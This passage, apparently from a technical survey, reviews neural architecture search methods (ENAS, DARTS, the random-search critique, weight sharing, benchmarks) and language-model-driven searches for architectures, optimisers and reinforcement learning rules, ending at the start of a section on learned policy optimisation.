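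The search alternates between two phases. In the first, the controller picks a candidate for each batch, and gradient descent updates the weights that candidate uses. In the second, the weights stay fixed, and the controller learns from each candidate's accuracy on one batch of validation images. At the end, Pham and colleagues sampled several candidates, kept the one that did best on a single validation batch, and trained it from scratch.

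ENAS found its cells in 11.5 hours on one GPU. The cells reached an error of 2.89%, compared with 2.65% for NASNet-A. To show that the search mattered, Pham and colleagues also trained a random pair of cells from the same space. Under the same conditions, the random pair had an error of 6.77% and the searched pair 3.54%, but the comparison used only one random pair.

### DARTS

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller. On each connection (edge) of the cell, the search network runs all the candidate operations and adds up their outputs, with weights that come from a score α for each operation:

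```
pₖ = exp(αₖ) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ)
output = Σₖ pₖ·oₖ(x)
```

The scores are ordinary numbers, so the outer loop can follow a meta-gradient. Each round takes one step on the scores using validation images and one step on the network's weights w using training images:

```
α ← α − ηₐ·∇α L_val( w − ξ·∇w L_train(w, α), α )
w ← w − η·∇w L_train(w, α)
```

The first line looks one training step of size ξ ahead, as MAML does. Setting ξ to zero saves computation but ignores how the weights would respond to a change in the scores. Liu and colleagues give an example with one score and one weight, where L_train = (w − α)² and L_val = αw − 2α + 1. Training moves w towards α, so the validation loss of a trained network is (α − 1)², and the best score is 1. With ξ = 0, the gradient for α is w − 2, and the search settles at α = w = 2, where the validation loss is 1 instead of 0. With ξ = 0.1, it settles at α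 = 1.67. With ξ = 0.5, one step trains w completely, and the search finds α = 1. One step comes nowhere near fully training a real network, so DARTS has the short-horizon bias of any heavily truncated outer loop. Looking ahead still lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from 3.00% to 2.76%, whereas first-order MAML had performed almost as well as full MAML.

The DARTS search took 1.5 GPU-days without the lookahead and 4 with it. The longer search used about a five-hundredth of the GPU time of NASNet's. In a network small enough for phones, the best DARTS cell had an error of 26.7% on ImageNet, compared with 26.0% for NASNet-A and 24.3% for the best AmoebaNet.

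At the end of the search, DARTS turns the mixture into an ordinary network by keeping the highest-scoring operation on each edge and the two strongest edges into each node. Suppose an edge has three operations with scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, so the mixture weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Keeping only the first operation discards about half the weight of the mixture that the search trained.

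The discarded half can matter a great deal. Suppose the three operations output 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 for some input, and the rest of the network works best with 1.5. The mixture gives 0.51 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 1.6 + 0.19 × 3.2 ≈ 1.5, which is almost perfect, so the gradients are close to zero and the scores barely change. DARTS then keeps the first operation, which is off by 0.7 on its own, although the second is off by only 0.1. Retraining from scratch lets the chosen operation adjust, but the scores measured how much each operation contributed to the mixture, and the final network needs the one that works best alone. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists this gap among the method's limitations.

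The final network also has more cells and channels than the supernet, which had to fit on one GPU. Liu and colleagues searched with 8 cells and 16 channels, then built a network with 20 cells and 36 channels. Searching with 20 cells did not improve the result (2.88% error), though they had to cut the channels to 6 to fit that supernet in memory.

### The random-search critique

Li and Talwalkar asked how much of this progress came from the search strategies. They replaced the controller and the scores with random sampling. They trained the shared weights using a random candidate for each batch, used those weights to rank several thousand random candidates, and trained the top one from scratch.

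| Search | Computation for the search | Weights | Test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 11,200 to 22,400 GPU-days | 37.4M | 3.65% |
| NASNet-A | 1,350 to 2,000 GPU-days | 3.3M | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B (regularised evolution) | 3,150 GPU-days | 2.8M | 2.55% |
| ENAS | 0.45 GPU-days | 4.6M | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 4 GPU-days | 3.3M | 2.76% |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.7 GPU-days | 4.3M | 2.85% |

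All the rows except the first use cutout, which hides a random square of each training image, and the GPUs differ between rows. Random search and DARTS differ by 0.09 points, about the standard deviation between repeated trainings of one network. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, random search found a recurrent cell with a test perplexity of 55.5, against 55.7 for DARTS. A second run of random search with different random seeds gave a worse 56.5, so neither method is clearly ahead.

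Li and Talwalkar also tried random search without weight sharing. They used ASHA, a standard tuning method that trains many networks briefly, then repeatedly gives the best quarter four times more training. With about the same computation as DARTS, they tested over 700 networks on CIFAR-10 and over 300 on Penn Treebank, where they reached a perplexity of 56.4. The published figure for ENAS was 56.3, which they could not reproduce. The original papers had used much weaker random baselines, with one network for ENAS and 8 or 24 for DARTS.

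The number of draws makes a large difference. The chance that at least one of n random networks belongs to the best 1% of the space is:

```
1 − 0.99ⁿ
n = 1: 1%      n = 24: 21%      n = 300: 95%
```

This holds for a space of any size, as long as the draws are independent. Finding the good network among the 300 still requires a reliable estimate of performance. The calculation also does not measure how good the best 1% is. If only one network in a million is worth having, 300 draws have a 0.03% chance of including one.

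Reproducibility was poor as well. Li and Talwalkar checked 12 search methods from leading conferences in 2018 and 2019, and none came with everything needed to reproduce the published result exactly. When they reran DARTS four times and trained the resulting networks, the network that was best after 100 epochs was the worst after 600.

### How badly shared weights rank networks

Weight sharing works only if a candidate that does well with shared weights also does well when trained separately. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a space of 64 networks, small enough to train each one separately ten times and find the true ranking.

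Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, and a tau of 0.5 means that the rankings agree on 75% of all pairs. Rankings from shared weights had an average tau of 0.46 to 0.51 with the true ranking, while training each network separately once gave 0.80. The network ranked first with shared weights was on average about 16th to 19th of 64 in the true ranking. Tau also varied between 0.1 and 0.7 over the last ten epochs of one run, so the "best" network depended on when the search stopped. Candidates interfere with each other because each batch changes weights that other candidates use. Training one candidate on a single extra batch at the end could move it to the top of the ranking.

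But shared weights did identify bad networks fairly reliably. Zhang and colleagues suggest using them to discard candidates, then training each remaining one individually for a few batches. Five batches, starting from a fully trained supernet, raised tau to almost 0.8, which is as good as separate training.

Other groups found similar problems in larger spaces. Yu, Suito and colleagues (2020) report that leading search methods did no better on average than picking an architecture at random, and that weight sharing degraded the ranking of candidates. *DSNAS* (2020) measured a low correlation between accuracy during search and final accuracy in two more methods.

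### Training recipes

*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) took the critique further. It compared eight methods, on five image datasets, with the average random network from each method's own search space, trained in the same way. This is a weaker baseline than random search, which returns the best of many sampled networks. Even so, the searched networks were worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 combinations and beat them by more than 1% in only 7.

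On CIFAR-10 the largest gain from any search was 0.69 percentage points. Yang and colleagues then took eight random networks from the DARTS space and changed only how they trained them. Stronger image distortion, randomly dropped connections, more channels and 1,500 epochs instead of 600 together added over 3 points. The best network reached 98.15% accuracy, only 0.25 points below the record at the time.

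The search space left little room for improvement. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random networks from it, and their accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%. Even a perfect search strategy could hardly have gained more than about half a point over a random draw. Replacing the operations with a deliberately poor set, including 11×11 filters, lowered the typical accuracy by just 0.18 points, so most of the quality came from the hand-designed way of connecting and stacking cells. Retraining the same network from another random start changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, enough to change the ranking of 32 networks substantially (Kendall's tau 0.48). Increasing the number of cells from 8 to 20 changed the ranking about as much.

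A similar problem had already appeared in language modelling. Zoph and Le's recurrent cell beat every earlier model on Penn Treebank, with a perplexity of 62.4. Within about a year, an ordinary LSTM with better-tuned settings reached 59.5 with fewer than half the weights. As in the optimiser comparisons, the original baselines had been badly tuned.

### Replies to the critique

The critics had shown that many claimed gains were not due to search, but not that search cannot work. One response was to make experiments repeatable. For a tabular benchmark, researchers train every network in a search space and publish the results, so that a search can look up a network's accuracy instead of training it. Anyone can then run a search strategy hundreds of times on a laptop. NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201 are the best-known examples. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*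 (2019) recommends comparing every new method with both random sampling and random search.

A search space must be small for anyone to train every network in it, which limits the benchmarks. *Accelerating Multi-Objective Neural Architecture Search by Random-Weight Evaluation* (2021) calls most of them toy spaces, with NAS-Bench-301 as an exception because it covers a realistic space of cells. The DARTS space it covers has roughly 10¹⁸ networks, too many to train, so NAS-Bench-301 uses a model fitted to a sample of trained networks to predict accuracy.

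Lookup tables also made it easy to test estimates that take very little compute. *Neural Architecture Search without Training* scores a network before training. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given image, so each image gets a binary code. If two images have the codes 1011 and 1001, the untrained network barely distinguishes them. Networks that give different images very different codes tend to train better. Scoring takes seconds per network, but it relies on a statistical tendency, so it can only narrow the set of candidates.

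A second response was to search among networks that differ more from one another. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared weight sharing with random search on progressively larger search spaces for image classification and object detection. Weight sharing did substantially better on some large, realistic tasks, although the result depended on the problem. This is consistent with the critique, since a search strategy can only outperform random search where good networks are rare.

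Hardware-aware search changed the goal. A phone must process an image within a fraction of a second, and people are poor at guessing which of many designs will be fast on a particular chip. In *MnasNet* (2018), Tan, Chen and colleagues measured each candidate's delay on a real phone and used the reward:

```
reward = accuracy × (delay / target)^(−0.07)
```

The search that produced MnasNet scored each network by its accuracy multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the network gets slower. With a target of 80 milliseconds, a network with 75% accuracy that just meets the target scores 0.75. One with 76% accuracy that takes 160 milliseconds scores lower, at 0.76 × 0.953 = 0.724. MnasNet was 1.8 times as fast as MobileNetV2, a leading hand-designed network for phones, and half a percentage point more accurate. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) used a related reward to find a small network, then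 enlarged it by a hand-made rule. The largest version reached 84.3% on ImageNet. An enlarged AmoebaNet had the same accuracy with more than eight times as many weights.

### Searches over transformers

A transformer takes much longer to train than an image network, so fewer candidates can be tested. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) therefore started its evolutionary search for translation models from the ordinary transformer, and gave long training only to candidates that did well early. The winner used convolutions in its lower layers and attention higher up. At about 7 million weights, it scored 0.7 points higher than the transformer on BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality. With 37.6% fewer weights than a large transformer, it matched that model's score.

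*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) gave the search more freedom. Its candidates were programs made of basic TensorFlow operations, again starting from the transformer, and each had a fixed amount of training time, so a slow network had fewer steps in which to learn. Two changes accounted for most of the improvement:

- The search squared the output of the ReLU function. Inputs of −2, 0.5 and 3 become 0, 0.25 and 9 instead of 0, 0.5 and 3.
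- It added a small convolution after the layers that compute attention's queries, keys and values, so that each position also takes in its immediate predecessors.

With 500 million weights, Primer reached the same loss as the 2019 design of Google's T5 model using a quarter of the training computation. With 1.9 billion weights, it needed a third of the training computation of an ordinary transformer to answer equally well when shown one example.

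Those figures resemble the early speedups for new optimisers, and deserve the same suspicion. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt many published changes to the transformer, including the Evolved Transformer, in a single codebase, and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. The Evolved Transformer never became a standard design. Squared ReLU did find users, including NVIDIA, which used it in Nemotron-4, a language model with 340 billion weights released in 2024. As a one-line change, squared ReLU spread more easily than a whole searched architecture, much as Lion was easier to adopt than VeLO.

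### Search without language models in 2025 and 2026

Search had its clearest practical success in vision networks for phones and other small devices, where delay has a measurable limit. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes searched networks as routinely competitive with hand-designed ones on benchmark tasks. That is a modest result for a method introduced to replace hand design, and large language models still use a transformer that people designed, with small modifications.

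Researchers have kept reducing the computation. *Meta knowledge assisted Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists evolutionary searches that took 2,750, 35, 27 and 4 GPU-days. Its own method, MetaNAS, addresses the problem that a single hand-made learning-rate schedule suits some candidates and handicaps others, which is close to the problem Yang and colleagues found. Before the search, MetaNAS learns a schedule that sets the learning rate from the training loss. It then trains each candidate for a few epochs, predicts its final error and completes the training only if the predicted error is low enough. The learned schedule resembles the one in Celo, but it only has to work for networks from one search space.

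According to *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), random search often matches or surpasses structured methods on a fixed budget, because performance usually depends on only a few of the choices being searched. If two choices out of twenty matter, every random draw tests a new combination of those two, while a grid repeats the same few values.

People still design the search space. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, argue that tabular benchmarks made this worse, since most later research used the same cell-based image spaces. In their system, a language model builds the space, but the default search step is still regularised evolution. They also collect results for conventional methods on 17 less familiar tasks, such as classifying heart signals and predicting fluid flow.

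On ten of these tasks, a DARTS variant beat a standard hand-designed image network on seven but beat an expert's task-specific design on only three. On the other seven tasks, choosing the best of six conventional search methods for each task gave an average error of 15.0%, against 26.2% for ResNet-18, another standard image network. That choice favours the searches. Still, it is plausible that search helps most where nobody has spent years on the design, and that experts who know the problem usually remain ahead.

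Einspace is an attempt to loosen the hand-made search space. It defines networks by a grammar, a set of rules for assembling them from smaller parts, which gives a far larger and more varied space than a cell space. On the same seven tasks, the best einspace variants had an average error of 19.2%, worse than the best conventional searches, though they did clearly better on two tasks with text input. Jeong and colleagues point out that a grammar is hard to combine with weight sharing and that somebody still has to write it.

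## Language models as the search process

Large language models can write the candidate programs for a search. Many of these programs work, unlike random ones, because the models were trained on so much published code.

### The loop

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is the best-known version. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it runs. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns a score. The system then repeats this cycle:

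1. It picks a program from a database of earlier candidates, usually one with a high score.
2. It puts the program's code into a prompt and asks the language model for a better version.
3. It runs the new program in the evaluator.
4. It adds the program to the database if it works and scores well.

In a search for an optimiser, the evaluator would train a small network with each candidate and return the loss. The database usually holds several separate populations, or the best program of each length or type, so that near-copies of one early success don't crowd out other programs.

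The cycle resembles regularised evolution, with a language model in place of random mutation. Each mutation in the search that found Lion altered only one line, whereas a language model can add a running average, use it in the step and adjust the learning rate in a single edit. Each proposal takes much more computation than a random mutation, so these searches test far fewer programs. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that they usually test tens of programs, compared with tens of thousands for Lion.

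The training text that makes a language model's proposals useful also biases them towards published ideas. How much this narrows the search depends on which decisions the designers leave to the model.

### Architecture search with a language model

In AgentNAS, the system of Jeong and colleagues, a language model designs a network and a conventional search refines it. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposes up to eight networks at a time, along with their training settings. The system trains each for 30% of the planned epochs, and the model reads the results before proposing more. After at most 160 networks, the system fully trains the best eight and uses the best of those as the seed for the conventional search.

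The model then divides the seed into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each, such as a different block of layers. Ten slots with four alternatives each would give about a million networks. Regularised evolution tests up to 160 of the combinations.

AgentNAS beat the best published result on 11 of 17 tasks. On seven classification tasks, the best conventional searches had an average error of 15.0%, the model's seed network 14.1% and the refined network 13.1%, so the model and the search contributed about equally to the improvement. The model had no description of these tasks and worked out the subject of only one, chess, from the data, so it could not simply recall a known solution for each dataset.

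Most of these results come from single runs. Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks ten times each, and the search improved significantly on the seed in three. On one of those three, the published error of 38.7% was among the best of the ten runs, which averaged 45.2%. This average is still lower than the earlier record of 48.2%.

The choice of search algorithm made little difference, as in the random-search critique of earlier methods. Random search and evolution each won three of the six tasks. The search space mattered more. On a task made of tiled photographs, random search reached an error of 11.3% after 160 networks in the model's space, and 69.1% after 1,000 networks in einspace, the grammar-based space. But the search can't improve a network if the space contains nothing better. On a fluid-flow prediction task, every alternative that Sonnet wrote for the main layers kept the seed's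 basic operation, and the search did not improve the network. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, included a different operation, which the search then chose. Two weaker models sometimes wrote alternatives that did not work.

Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) leave much less to the language model in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*. When they asked a language model to improve a network's code directly, it often produced familiar patterns. Their system, LLMasTool, first extracts 1,422 ready-made modules from public code libraries, without using a language model. It represents a network as a tree, with the whole network at the top, then blocks, layers and settings. An ordinary program picks the kind of edit, such as swapping one module for another, and often the place too. The language model fills in the remaining details.

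The program picks edits by Thompson sampling, a method that balances trying promising options against trying untested ones. Suppose swapping a module has raised accuracy in 3 of 10 attempts, and inserting one has done so in 1 of 2. If the program adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, the estimated success rates are 4/12 = 33% and 2/4 = 50%, but the second is much less certain. For each edit, the program draws a random value from the range of plausible rates, then uses the edit with the highest draw. It usually chooses insertion but sometimes tries swapping.

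Yoshimura and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time. Each version tested 100 networks, trained for one epoch on 100 categories of ImageNet:

| Version of the search | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting network, no search | 24.2% |
| The model rewrites the code | 28.6% |
| The model chooses every edit to the tree | 33.4% |
| The program chooses the direction, and prompts ask the model to use its knowledge or go against it | 34.0% |
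| Some prompts also leave the model very little to decide | 36.2% |
| The program can also repeat kinds of edit that worked | 38.9% |
| Thompson sampling also chooses the kind of edit and prompt | 40.8% |

Accuracy rose as the model decided less, but the model, Qwen3-8B, is small, and a stronger one might suffer less from the same bias. The search also relied on people's earlier designs for its modules, and the full system reached 33.2% when limited to basic modules and those of the starting network. In longer tests on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, its best network reached 77.8%, compared with 76.0% for the best earlier search that used a language model.

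The model can also learn from the search. In *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on the successful networks it generated over 22 cycles. They added a network to the training data only if it reached 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after one epoch and its code was not a near-duplicate. Average accuracy rose from 28% to 49%. This result is modest, because simple hand-designed networks reach 35% to 45% under the same conditions and nobody fully trained the new networks. The model added 455 networks, but the filter measured overlap in code, which is weak evidence of whether an idea is new.

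### A ten-week architecture project

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one language model propose a change, write the code, run the experiment and record the result about 100 times over ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours. The model worked on a vision transformer whose attention compares channels (the features computed from an image) instead of positions in the image. Standard recipes do not fit this kind of network.

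Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The first accepted change, adding a standard feedforward layer to each block, accounted for 80% of that gain. The rest came slowly:

| Experiments in the first stage | Successes | Average gain per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 4 | 5.71 points |
| 7 to 13 | 5 | 0.32 points |
| 14 to 42 | 6 | 0.17 points |

Safdar and Saadeldin then gave the agent access to research papers and told it that it could change the network's code as well as its settings. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and the success rate recovered to 38%. The researchers changed several things at once, so they cannot tell how much the papers helped. The agent kept returning to a small set of well-known papers and seldom used recent or little-cited ones.

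The project's rules also kept the agent cautious. It kept a change if accuracy improved and otherwise reverted it, which is plain hill-climbing. This method never accepts two changes that each do harm alone but work well together. The model was also cautious by itself. After a bold idea failed, it proposed small changes for several turns, even when the rules allowed another bold one. Late in the project, it repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should try a different family of operations, but the next experiment was again a variation on the current one.

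Findings did not always carry over to larger tasks. Blending pairs of training images hurt performance on CIFAR-10 and improved it on CIFAR-100, but the agent rechecked such settings only after a person told it to. The experiment was a single run with no human researcher working on the same problem, so it cannot show whether a person would have done better.

### Writing reinforcement learning algorithms

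Goldie and colleagues compared language models with other outer loops on the same problems. One method used evolution strategies or meta-gradients to train a neural network that replaces part of a reinforcement learning algorithm. Others trained a second network or fitted a formula to copy the first network. The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, instead wrote programs, starting from a hand-designed algorithm and using the scores of earlier attempts.

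| Part of the algorithm to replace | Inputs | Starting program | Result for the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large changes in behaviour | 7 | PPO | Worst on the training tasks, best on new ones |
| Simple optimiser | 8 | SGD | Best on both |
| Optimiser with extra inputs, without memory | 20 | SGD | Failed |
| Optimiser with extra inputs, compared with a recurrent network | 20 | Adam | Better than the network on new tasks |
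| Whole rule for updating behaviour | 19 | None available | Not tested |

The programs probably transferred well because they stayed close to algorithms that already work on many tasks. The best program in the fourth row was nearly Adam. The tests also favoured the programs, because Goldie and colleagues tuned learning rates separately for each environment. When the language model was given many unfamiliar inputs, it could not combine them usefully, even though the prompt explained each one, and many of its programs crashed. Neural networks could use all the inputs but fitted the training tasks more closely. Formulas fitted to copy the networks rarely outperformed them, which counts against the idea from the Lion work that a formula generalises better just because it is a formula. Each search ran only once, and o3-mini is far behind current models.

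A search that starts from a known algorithm stays near it. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) therefore had a language model write complete training procedures without two standard parts: value estimates that learn from their own predictions, and the usual split between a network that chooses actions and one that evaluates them. At each step, the model either rewrote one whole component of a procedure or combined two procedures. The search picked pairs that scored well and had different code, because combining near-copies produces another near-copy.

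Every candidate was trained from scratch 25 times, with five random starts on each of five small control tasks. A generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, so a ten-generation search used roughly 1,200 GPU-hours. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 reached scores of 0.65 to 0.69 and Claude 4.5 Opus 0.37 to 0.47.

One of the two best procedures learns a model of the environment, plans a few steps ahead with it and trains the agent to imitate the plans. Sygkounas and colleagues compared both with four standard algorithms on ten tasks, five of them new. At least one evolved procedure beat every standard algorithm on three tasks and tied on two. On a simulated swimmer, the better evolved procedure scored 248 against 95 for PPO, but on a two-legged walker it scored 1,604 against 4,595 for SAC, another standard algorithm. The evolved procedures had an extra round of tuning for each task, and the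 comparison used the peak score from each training run, although performance often fell afterwards. With the most common recipe banned, the language model produced procedures that Sygkounas and colleagues describe as new combinations of existing mechanisms.

### AlphaEvolve and algorithms for games

Google DeepMind has applied AlphaEvolve to learning algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) started from a version of counterfactual regret minimisation. This method plays a game against itself many times and records a regret for each action, which measures how much better that action would have done than the strategy played. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so with regrets of 3, 1 and −2 it next plays the first action 75% of the time,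 the second 25% and the third never. The final strategy is an average of the strategies from all rounds.

The model could rewrite the code that adds up regrets, the code that turns them into a strategy and the code that averages strategies. The evaluator ran each candidate for 1,000 rounds on four small games and measured exploitability, which is how much players could gain by switching to the best reply. The resulting program had the lowest exploitability of all the algorithms on 15 of 18 games. The search did not use 14 of those 18 games.

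Li, Schultz and colleagues then removed parts of the program and found that three did most of the work:

- The program ignores the first 500 rounds when it averages.
- It forgets negative regrets almost at once.
- It predicts the next regrets and raises them to the power 1.5. For regrets of 3 and 1, this changes the split from 75% and 25% to about 84% and 16%.

A simple program with only these parts was roughly six times as exploitable as the original on the training games, but about a quarter less exploitable than the original on the test games. The rest of the code had mostly fitted the training games. The 500-round delay may be a milder case of the same problem, since it is exactly half the length of the search runs. All three parts extend existing techniques, but the search set them to values that people had not tried.

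### Searching for a search strategy

AlphaEvolve's settings, such as how often to improve the best program and how often to try something different, are fixed in advance. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) adds another loop that changes them. A search strategy in EvoX is a piece of code that chooses which earlier program to modify, which others to show the model, and whether to ask for a small refinement, a redesign or a change of any kind.

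Each strategy runs for a window of W attempts. If the best score has hardly risen, a language model writes a new strategy after reading the records of earlier ones and a summary of the current programs. The programs found so far stay in the database. The score for a strategy is:

```
J = (improvement in the best score) · log(1 + score at the start) / √W
```

Raising the best score from 20 to 22 in ten attempts gives a J of 1.93, while raising it from 2 to 4 gives 0.69. J gives more weight to gains from a higher starting score because progress is usually harder for programs that are already good. But a strategy that explores now and improves the score three windows later gets a low J, so the short-horizon bias recurs in how search strategies are evaluated.

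With 100 attempts per task, EvoX beat three open systems on 96% of its mathematics and computer-systems tasks. When it assigned models to graphics chips, it scored 30.5, compared with 26.3 for the best of the other systems and 21.9 for the best human design. On one circle-packing problem, it scored 2.636, compared with 2.635 for AlphaEvolve. None of these tasks involves training a neural network. A training run takes much longer to evaluate than a packing of circles, so a loop that needs many attempts to judge each strategy would take more computing time if it were used on training.

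### Tuning, recombination and new ideas

The most direct test of language models as optimiser designers is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. Contestants can change only the optimiser, its schedule, the starting weights and related settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect let two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, work on the contest for two weeks that spring. They made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

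Both winning entries combined published methods, including variants of Muon and the matrix-based optimiser SOAP, with heavily tuned settings. In a separate run, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents also tested new optimisers without first retuning the learning rate, a mistake seen in the optimiser comparisons too. In the first run this led them to drop SOAP, which later became part of the record entries. They tended to add components and seldom removed any. A round of removing parts and retuning the rest saved about 20 steps, a third of Claude Code's lead over the human record.

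The agents depended on a steady supply of ideas from people. Several of their entries used Polar Express, a new solution to a problem that the agents had not raised themselves. It sets the polynomials in Muon's orthogonalisation step. According to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), Robert Gower, David Persson and Noah Amsel worked out the best polynomial for each round mathematically, instead of repeating one polynomial as Muon's original design did.

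Language models can contribute to genuinely new methods when the question is precise. Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta, in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, built a system called AutoOPT that looks for the fastest gradient method for a given class of functions. A numerical solver first finds the step sizes with the best worst-case guarantee. A language model then guesses the formula behind the numbers and writes a proof, and the proof checker Lean verifies it. One result is a new method for smooth convex functions, which have no separate valleys. After N steps it guarantees:

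```
‖gradient‖² ≤ ϖ⁴ · L² · ‖starting point − minimum‖² / (N + 1)⁴
```

L limits how quickly the gradient can change, and ϖ ≈ 2.622 is the lemniscate constant, which comes from the geometry of a figure-eight curve. Doubling the number of steps shrinks the bound about sixteenfold. The bound's constant factor is 1.35 times better than the previous best, and Kim and colleagues know of no earlier link between the lemniscate constant and optimisation. The solver found the method, and the language model explained and proved it. The guarantee assumes exact gradients and a convex loss, neither of which holds in network training.

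AutoOPT used GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are close to the models in the contest, so much of the difference in outcome probably comes from the task. A worst-case guarantee has an exact answer that a solver can find and Lean can check. No such guarantee exists for training a large network, so an agent has to judge an unfamiliar rule by noisy runs. A new rule also usually needs its own tuning before it looks good. Models are also improving quickly. Kim and colleagues cite an internal version of OpenAI's Astra that solved ten long-open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so the failed novelty run may already understate what agents can do.

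Some companies use such loops in their own work. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that writes kernels, the low-level routines that run a model's operations on a particular chip. These kernels run the same computation faster and leave the learning rule unchanged. People designed Muon, the leading optimiser for large language models. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the leading laboratories train with methods that their own models found, since many do not disclose their optimisers.

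## Reinforcement learning rules found by meta-learning

In reinforcement learning, an outer loop can replace the usual hand-designed procedures for constructing training targets, in addition to what it can change in other kinds of training. An agent that learns from rewards has to construct its own targets, whereas a network that learns to classify images gets the right answers from the dataset.

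### What a reinforcement learning rule determines

At each step an agent observes a state and picks an action. Its network outputs a probability for each action, and these probabilities are its policy. Most hand-designed rules also train the network to predict a value, the total reward the agent can expect from the current state onwards, with later rewards discounted. The rule must then supply targets for both the prediction and the policy.

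Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the network predicts a value of 5 for the current state. The agent acts, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state with a predicted value of 6. A common target for the first prediction is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the rule moves that prediction towards 6.4. The action turned out 1.4 better than expected, and this estimate of its advantage determines how strongly the rule raises the action's probability. Using the agent's next prediction to build a target for the current one is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn before a game ends, but errors in one prediction spread to others.

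Hand-made rules differ in nearly every part of this procedure. A2C uses the advantage as described, and PPO adds a limit on how far the policy can move in one update. DQN has no separate policy; it predicts a value for each action and usually takes the action with the highest value. Researchers also disagree about whether a value prediction is needed. According to *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), PPO needs a value model about as large as the language model it trains, while the newer GRPO replaces the value model by comparing several answers to the same question. Goldie and colleagues note that people often adapted these algorithms from supervised learning, where they work better. All this suggests that a search has more room to improve on hand-made rules here than on hand-made optimisers.

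Language models can write such rules as programs, as in the search by Sygkounas and colleagues and in *RLDISCOVER* (2026). The methods below instead meta-train a neural network to act as part or all of the rule.

### Learned Policy Gradient

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, let the outer loop determine both what the agent predicts and how it learns from the predictions. In their method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent outputs a policy π and a list y of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. An LSTM with meta-parameters φ processes a stretch of play from the last step to the first, so that later rewards can affect the targets for earlier steps. For each step it returns a number π̂ and a target ŷ, and the agent's weights θ change by:

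```
change in θ  ∝  π̂ · ∇ log π(action) − c · ∇ KL( y ‖ ŷ )
```

A positive π̂ makes the action more likely. A2C would use the advantage in place of π̂, which was 1.4 in the example above. KL measures how far y is from its target, and c sets the weight of that term. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so the LSTM replaces only the formulas that determine how the outputs should change.

The LSTM receives the reward, the discount, the probability of the chosen action, the predictions for the current and next states, and a signal that the episode has ended. It does not receive the observation or the identity of the action, so the same rule can train an agent in a maze or on a video game.

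The outer loop followed a truncated meta-gradient in 15 toy environments. Most were small grids with objects worth 1 or −1 points. In the others, the agent's first action determined a reward that came only at the end of the episode. Agents learned from 20 steps at a time, but episodes could last up to 2,000, so the predictions had to carry information about rewards beyond those 20 steps.

LPG beat A2C on most of the training environments. A version that learned only π̂ and used ordinary value predictions did much worse, so much of the gain came from learning what to predict. A small network could recover the true values from the 30 numbers almost as accurately as a standard value-learning method. It could also recover values at steeper discounts, which the standard method's single number could not provide. The outer loop had produced something like a value function, although none was specified.

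On Atari games, which are far more complex than the grids, LPG agents outperformed humans on 14 games but did worse than A2C overall. Performance improved as Oh and colleagues added training environments, especially those with delayed rewards. Meta-training needed several stabilisers, including a separate learning rate for each environment.

### Discovered Policy Optimisation

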